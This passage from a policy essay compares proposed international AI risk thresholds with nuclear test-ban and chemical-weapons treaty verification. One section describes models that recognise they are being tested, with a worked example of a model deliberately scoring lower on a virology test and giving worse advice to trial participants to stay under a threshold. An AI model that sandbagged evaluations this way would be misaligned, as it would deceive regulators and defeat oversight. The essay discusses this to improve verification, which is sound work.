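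The Chinese framework considers together where a model will be deployed, who might cause harm with it, and what ability would let them do so. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends only on ability. The Chinese approach reflects actual risk more closely, since a model behind a well-monitored service is less dangerous than the same model as a free download. But it makes comparison harder. An American tester who turns the filters off and a Chinese tester who takes them into account could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model crosses a threshold.

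In practice, both approaches have left testers unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading models in 2025 and found none above a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most of them were above the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic had reported similar uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

The Chinese government's guidance is vaguer. The first *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from a national standards committee, called for registering AI systems once their computing and reasoning abilities reached a certain threshold, but gave no figure for either.

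Chinese companies have also started to act on test results. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the downloadable files of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the model's scores on ExploitBench and another hacking test. OpenAI, CAISI and AISI also use ExploitBench, so hacking is probably the area where China and the West could most easily agree on a common score. They would need to agree soon, because OpenAI's Astra already scores 100% on ExploitBench.

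### What governments have agreed

The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024 is the closest governments have come to a common threshold. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed it, including the United States but not China. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and they promised to work on thresholds before the next summit.

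Six months earlier, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm but set no threshold. In Seoul, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), also promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, but each could set its own. The final statement of the Paris summit in February 2025 set no threshold either. China signed it, but the United States and the UK refused.

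On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but sets no common risk limits.

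After three years, governments have agreed on some wording about weapons but not on a number, test or baseline. Signatories could all endorse "meaningfully assist" even if they disagreed about whether it meant one point of uplift or twenty.

### Models that notice the test

International testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but some models can distinguish the two. In the joint exercise, an agent asked to create a fake identity and apply for an American social security number did so, while remarking that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven such cases in English. Unrealistic tools revealed the simulation in many of the tests, but not all.

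In that example, noticing the test may have made the agent look less safe than it was. A model could also do worse on purpose, as OpenAI's Astra did when told to. Say that a model would get 75% on a virology test, but recognises half of the questions as test questions and answers those at the 25% that guessing would earn:

0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 25% = 50%

If the threshold is 70%, a model that scores about 50% does not trigger regulation. A second country that repeats the test will also get about 50%, so agreement between the two laboratories doesn't show that the score reflects the model's real ability.

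An outcome threshold has the same weakness. If dozens of beginners ask about the same harmless laboratory procedure, a model might detect that they are taking part in a trial and give them slightly worse advice. Their low success rate would look like ordinary clumsiness. The problem mostly affects negative findings, since a model that succeeds has the ability whether or not it detected the trial. A state that says a model has crossed the threshold can therefore produce stronger evidence than a state that denies it.

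### One dispute, worked through twice

Two hypothetical countries agree to bar their companies from publishing the files of any model that crosses a certain threshold. Country A says that a new model from country B has crossed it, and country B denies this.

Suppose the threshold is 60% on a virology test with 400 questions. Country A's testers get 62% and the developer gets 57%, a difference of 20 questions. The obvious first step is for each to repeat the test with the other's prompt. If A then gets 57% and the developer gets 62%, their only remaining disagreement is about which prompt the agreement allows. A sentence in the agreement saying that the best permitted result counts would settle it in A's favour.

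If countries A and B can't reproduce each other's scores, they may have tested different versions of the model. A would then need the model's files, or supervised access to the computer that holds them. B might also say that A's questions had leaked into the training data by accident. A third party could then write new questions and keep them from both countries until the test.

Now suppose the threshold is 5 points of uplift for novices on harmless laboratory work, and each country runs a trial with 100 people in each group.

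| | Succeed without the model | Succeed with it | Uplift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A's trial | 10 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 8 points (−2 to 18) |
| Country B's trial | 10 of 100 | 11 of 100 | 1 point (−8 to 9) |
| Both together | 20 of 200 | 29 of 200 | 4.5 points (−2 to 11) |

Each country can claim that its own trial supports it, and the two results are compatible. Combining the trials makes the dispute harder to settle, because the combined estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. If the true uplift were 8 points, showing reliably that it was above 5 would take about 2,000 people in each group, or roughly $50 million at Active Site's cost per participant. Even then, B could argue that A's novices knew too much biology or that A's comparison group had used AI.

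| What the challenger needs | Score threshold | Outcome threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The exact version, for a few days | The exact version, for the whole trial |
| Secret test items | New questions that neither side has seen | None, but both sides must accept the tasks and the baseline |
| Safeguards removed | Yes, or refusals will lower the score | Yes, or the trial will measure the filters |
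| A laboratory | No | Yes, with trained staff and hundreds of novices |
| Time | Days or weeks | Months |
| Someone to break the deadlock | A third country's testing institute | A scientific panel, plus a rule on who bears the burden of proof |

Access would be the first obstacle under either threshold. CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 without permission because anyone could download them. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. The leading American models are closed, so Chinese testers already cannot download them. They can pay to use the public versions, but only the developer can switch off the filters around them.

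Even downloadable models need some preparation before testing. When CAISI measured capability, it disabled the outer filters on the American models but left every model's trained tendency to refuse in place. Anyone with a downloadable model's files can remove that tendency, so a challenger would want to test a version without it.

If two countries dispute a score, a third country's institute could run the test with observers from both. Singapore has the experience because it ran half of the joint exercise, though China might object that Singapore belongs to the same network as the United States. China's own candidate is WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation it has promoted, but the United States would be unlikely to accept a ruling from it. AI has no body to arbitrate such disputes yet, though arms control treaties offer models for one.

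A private auditor could also do the testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they think the top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor today could confirm the score of the model it received, but not that the developer had handed over its most capable one.

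A referee could not settle the outcome dispute so quickly. A shared procedure would at least remove the arguments about novices and baselines, but little exists to build on so far. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge" even for AI evaluations in general. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift. If other governments adopted something similar, A and B could run one large trial together. The interval would probably still include 5 points, so they would have to agree beforehand on who wins in that case.

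## Two arms control treaties that faced the same choice

The United States and the Soviet Union had a dispute like the one between Countries A and B. In 1974 they agreed to limit the size of their underground nuclear tests, and they then spent more than a decade arguing over whether Soviet tests were too big. The treaty limited a physical effect that each side could measure only through a proxy. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead combines a broad definition of chemical weapons with lists of named chemicals.

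### A limit of 150 kilotons

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, banned underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, starting on 31 March 1976. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. One negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the delegation left the figure to the American and Soviet leaders and expected something like 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

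The treaty gave neither country the right to put instruments at the other's test site, so each had to rely on its own equipment, mainly seismometers thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion shakes the ground as an earthquake does, so seismologists can give it a magnitude and convert that into a yield. The American conversion formula came from US tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara, whose yields the United States knew.

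The formula for one site does not work at another. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote published formulas for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and for Nevada. With m for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, they are:

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Take a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, which the treaty allows. Its magnitude is:

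4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 ≈ 6.082

An American analyst who puts that magnitude into the Nevada formula gets:

log Y = (6.082 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 2.669, so Y ≈ 467 kilotons

The legal test appears to be three times over the limit. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, gives a geological explanation. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of the seismic waves, while the old, cold, solid rock under the Soviet site transmits them strongly.

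### An argument about one number

Analysts could subtract a correction from Soviet magnitudes before using the Nevada formula. The table shows several corrections applied to the same legal test.

| Correction to the magnitude | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 130 kilotons |

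A change of 0.1 in the correction changes the estimated yield by about a third, so the choice of correction largely determined whether the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating. The US government chose 0.2 in 1977. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) says it did so "by bureaucratic fiat", although the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40.

Others thought the government had been too generous. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained that the Carter administration had used the correction to explain away tests that had looked like 300 kilotons, instead of confronting Moscow. The Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear test detection* reports that people who believed the Soviets were cheating put the yields at 260 to 800 kilotons. If the right correction is 0.2, a test at the legal limit would look like about 260 kilotons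 before it is corrected.

The accusers also pointed out that the largest tests at the Kazakh site rose from about magnitude 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 a few years later, which suggested that the Soviets had obeyed at first and then stopped. But the Soviet Union may have moved its bigger tests there from its Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya. In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty.

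### Checking the correction

Seismologists had ways to estimate the correction without Soviet help. The disputed magnitudes came from waves that travel down through the hot rock under Nevada, but explosions also produce surface waves, which largely avoid that rock. Evernden and Marsh compared the two kinds of waves for 33 Soviet tests. Without a correction, the deep waves gave yield estimates three to four times as high as the surface waves did. The estimates agreed best with a correction of 0.35 for the Arctic site and 0.45 for the Kazakh one.

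Intelligence about Soviet missiles provided a separate check. The CIA had estimated, without using seismic data, that several new Soviet warheads had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. A correction of 0.2 put five large Arctic tests from before the limit at 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known warhead, while a correction of 0.35 put them at 400 to 500 kilotons.

Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh estimated that the five largest recent tests in Kazakhstan averaged about 175 kilotons, slightly over the 150-kiloton limit. They expected further seismological detail to explain the excess, and argued that the Soviets would gain no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. The second argument is about motive, so it would not have persuaded anyone who already distrusted the Soviets.

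The Office of Technology Assessment looked at the whole pattern instead of individual tests. Depending on the method used to estimate yield, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could appear to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. Roughly the same number of American tests also appeared to exceed it when measured by the same method. Because measurements scatter, a country that tests at exactly the limit should expect about half of its readings to be above it.

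The two governments had partly foreseen this. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations but could be a reason for consultations, according to an encyclopedia article, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. An AI agreement could treat scores just over a pass mark the same way.

Scatter was the easier problem. Each estimate was usually said at the time to be uncertain by a factor of two, but averaging the estimates from ten tests of the same size would reduce this to a factor of about 1.25. If the correction is too small by 0.2, however, all ten estimates are 77% too high, and so is their average. Similarly, two AI institutes could get the same score for a model on a virology test and both be wrong about how much the model would help novices.

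### The experiment that ended the dispute

The *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* required each country to reveal the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the countries would exchange this data only at ratification. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* records that the United States first delayed ratification while it negotiated a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. Later the Senate withheld its consent, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, a doubt that the exchanged data might have settled.

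The data might not have been enough anyway. Many experts doubted its value because the United States would have had to take the Soviet figures on trust. Regulators have the same problem when a developer reports its own model's test results.

In 1988 the two countries agreed to jointly measure one explosion at each site. The American method, called CORRTEX, uses a cable in a hole drilled about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The Office of Technology Assessment put the method's uncertainty at a factor of 1.3, no better than seismic measurements could achieve at a properly calibrated site.

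The teams measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August and one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes 1991) cites a New York Times report that the Americans measured the Soviet explosion at 115 kilotons and the Soviets at 122. The official figures were still secret three years later. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom 1989) estimates the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, using only seismic waves.

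The White House wanted to use the experiment to persuade the Soviets to accept CORRTEX as a routine check, according to a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). The result also supported the seismologists who said that distant instruments were good enough with the right correction. The two governments agreed on a new verification protocol, dated 1 June 1990 (United Nations, *No. 29637. Union des Républiques Socialistes Soviétiques et États-Unis d'Amérique*, 1999). The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after the leaders signed it.

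Better measurements were only part of the reason. Relations had also improved since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and the experiment brought the two countries' weapons scientists together for the first time. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the chance to talk to American physicists had mattered more than the monitoring techniques. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes him and other participants making similar points about trust.

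Some uncertainty remained even after calibration. Sykes estimated that five Soviet tests since 1976 had yields of 157 to 170 kilotons, all consistent with the limit given the measurement error. The method could not reliably detect an excess of 10% or less, but it could have detected a test of more than about 190 kilotons. Both governments could accept this uncertainty because a slightly oversized test would have gained the other side very little.

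### What the limit did not stop

The 150-kiloton limit has lasted well as a trigger because a kiloton meant the same thing in 1990 as in 1974. It did less to slow weapons development. In a hydrogen bomb, a small first-stage explosion sets off a larger second one. Evernden and Marsh quote a Pentagon official who told Congress that designers could test the first stage at low yield and still be reasonably sure the full weapon would work. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that test limits had not prevented new types of warheads.

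Yield was therefore itself a proxy for the progress of each country's weapons programme, which the treaty could not measure. A limit on pretraining loss would have the same weakness.

### A definition and three lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member countries, defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or research into protective equipment, and its type and quantity fit that use. A waterworks may therefore keep tonnes of chlorine, but chlorine dropped on a town is a chemical weapon. Investigators from the treaty's enforcement body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in February 2018.

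Inspectors can't visit every owner of a toxic chemical and ask what it is for. The treaty therefore adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and bases most of its routine declarations and inspections on them.

| List | Typical chemicals | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX and others with little or no peaceful use | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for a few permitted purposes |
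| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, which has uses in inks and in making mustard gas | Inspections of plants that handle more than 10 tonnes a year, for most chemicals on the list |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a wartime gas that is now a raw material for plastics | Inspections of plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year |

Inspectors also visit some large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, mainly to check that they are not secretly making listed ones.

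The Novichok nerve agents were the hardest test of the separate roles of the definition and the lists. Soviet chemists developed the agents in the 1970s and 1980s, and one of them, Vil Mirzayanov, helped reveal the programme in 1992, shortly before the Convention opened for signature, but the lists left the agents out. As late as 2013, the OPCW's scientific advisers said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

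A Novichok agent made as a weapon was illegal under the Convention's definition from the day the Convention came into force. But because Novichok agents were not on a list, states had no routine duty to declare plants that made them or to admit inspectors. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. On 4 March 2018, somebody used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England.

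Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical in April, and it counted as a chemical weapon without any amendment to the treaty. The dispute was about who had made and used the agent, not whether the ban covered it.

Changing the list took much longer. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions in October 2018, and Russia then made its own proposal. Member countries adopted additions from both proposals in November 2019, the first time they had changed the lists. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack and nearly 28 years after Mirzayanov's revelations.

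The new entries proved incomplete within weeks. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned, and the OPCW found that the poison was a nerve agent similar to the newly listed ones but not on the list. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon still covered its use.

The definition stayed useful longer than the lists, but in both poisonings it helped only after somebody had used the weapon. Under the Convention, any member can investigate sooner by demanding a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, whether or not a listed chemical is involved. No country did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Demanding an inspection means accusing another government, which is politically riskier than a routine visit to a listed plant.

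An AI law could copy this arrangement. Reaching a set score on a named test would trigger a routine examination, and a broad outcome threshold would still apply to a dangerous model that reached none of those scores. The named tests would need far quicker updates than the chemical lists got.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear test has a yield whether or not anybody measures it, although the two countries may have counted slightly different parts of the energy released. But uplift has no single value, because it depends on the people, the tasks and the baseline chosen. Two countries would have to agree on all three before their results could conflict.

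A seismic calibration also stays valid much longer than a calibration of AI benchmark scores would. The geology of Kazakhstan doesn't change from year to year, so one well-measured explosion there helped analysts reinterpret tests from the previous decade. Benchmark scores could need a new calibration for each new model. A trial that linked virology scores to laboratory success in 2026 could be a poor guide by 2028, because novices would have become better at using AI and developers might have trained new models on similar questions.

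The Soviet Union also couldn't stop seismic waves from reaching foreign instruments, whereas an AI developer can keep a model entirely inside its own data centres, where outsiders may not know it exists. Some models can also detect that they are being measured and respond differently, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring seismic waves through rock.

Cyberattack is closer to the nuclear case, because two countries could watch a model attack an agreed target and see whether it succeeds.

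The chemical comparison has different weaknesses. The Convention's rules depend on what an owner intends to do with a chemical, and the type and quantity give inspectors some evidence of that intention. A general-purpose AI model serves millions of people with different intentions, and its developer may have no harmful purpose. An outcome threshold for AI therefore has to refer to what the model makes possible, and nobody has a test for that as good as the one that identified the Salisbury agent. Several laboratories can independently analyse the same chemical sample, but they can't find "meaningful assistance" by examining a model's files.

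The lists also go out of date in different ways. The chemical schedules omitted Novichok agents, but sarin still belonged on them because it is as deadly now as it was in 1997. A list of AI tests can go out of date even if it omits nothing, because a free model on a laptop may later reach a score that only a handful of frontier models once could.
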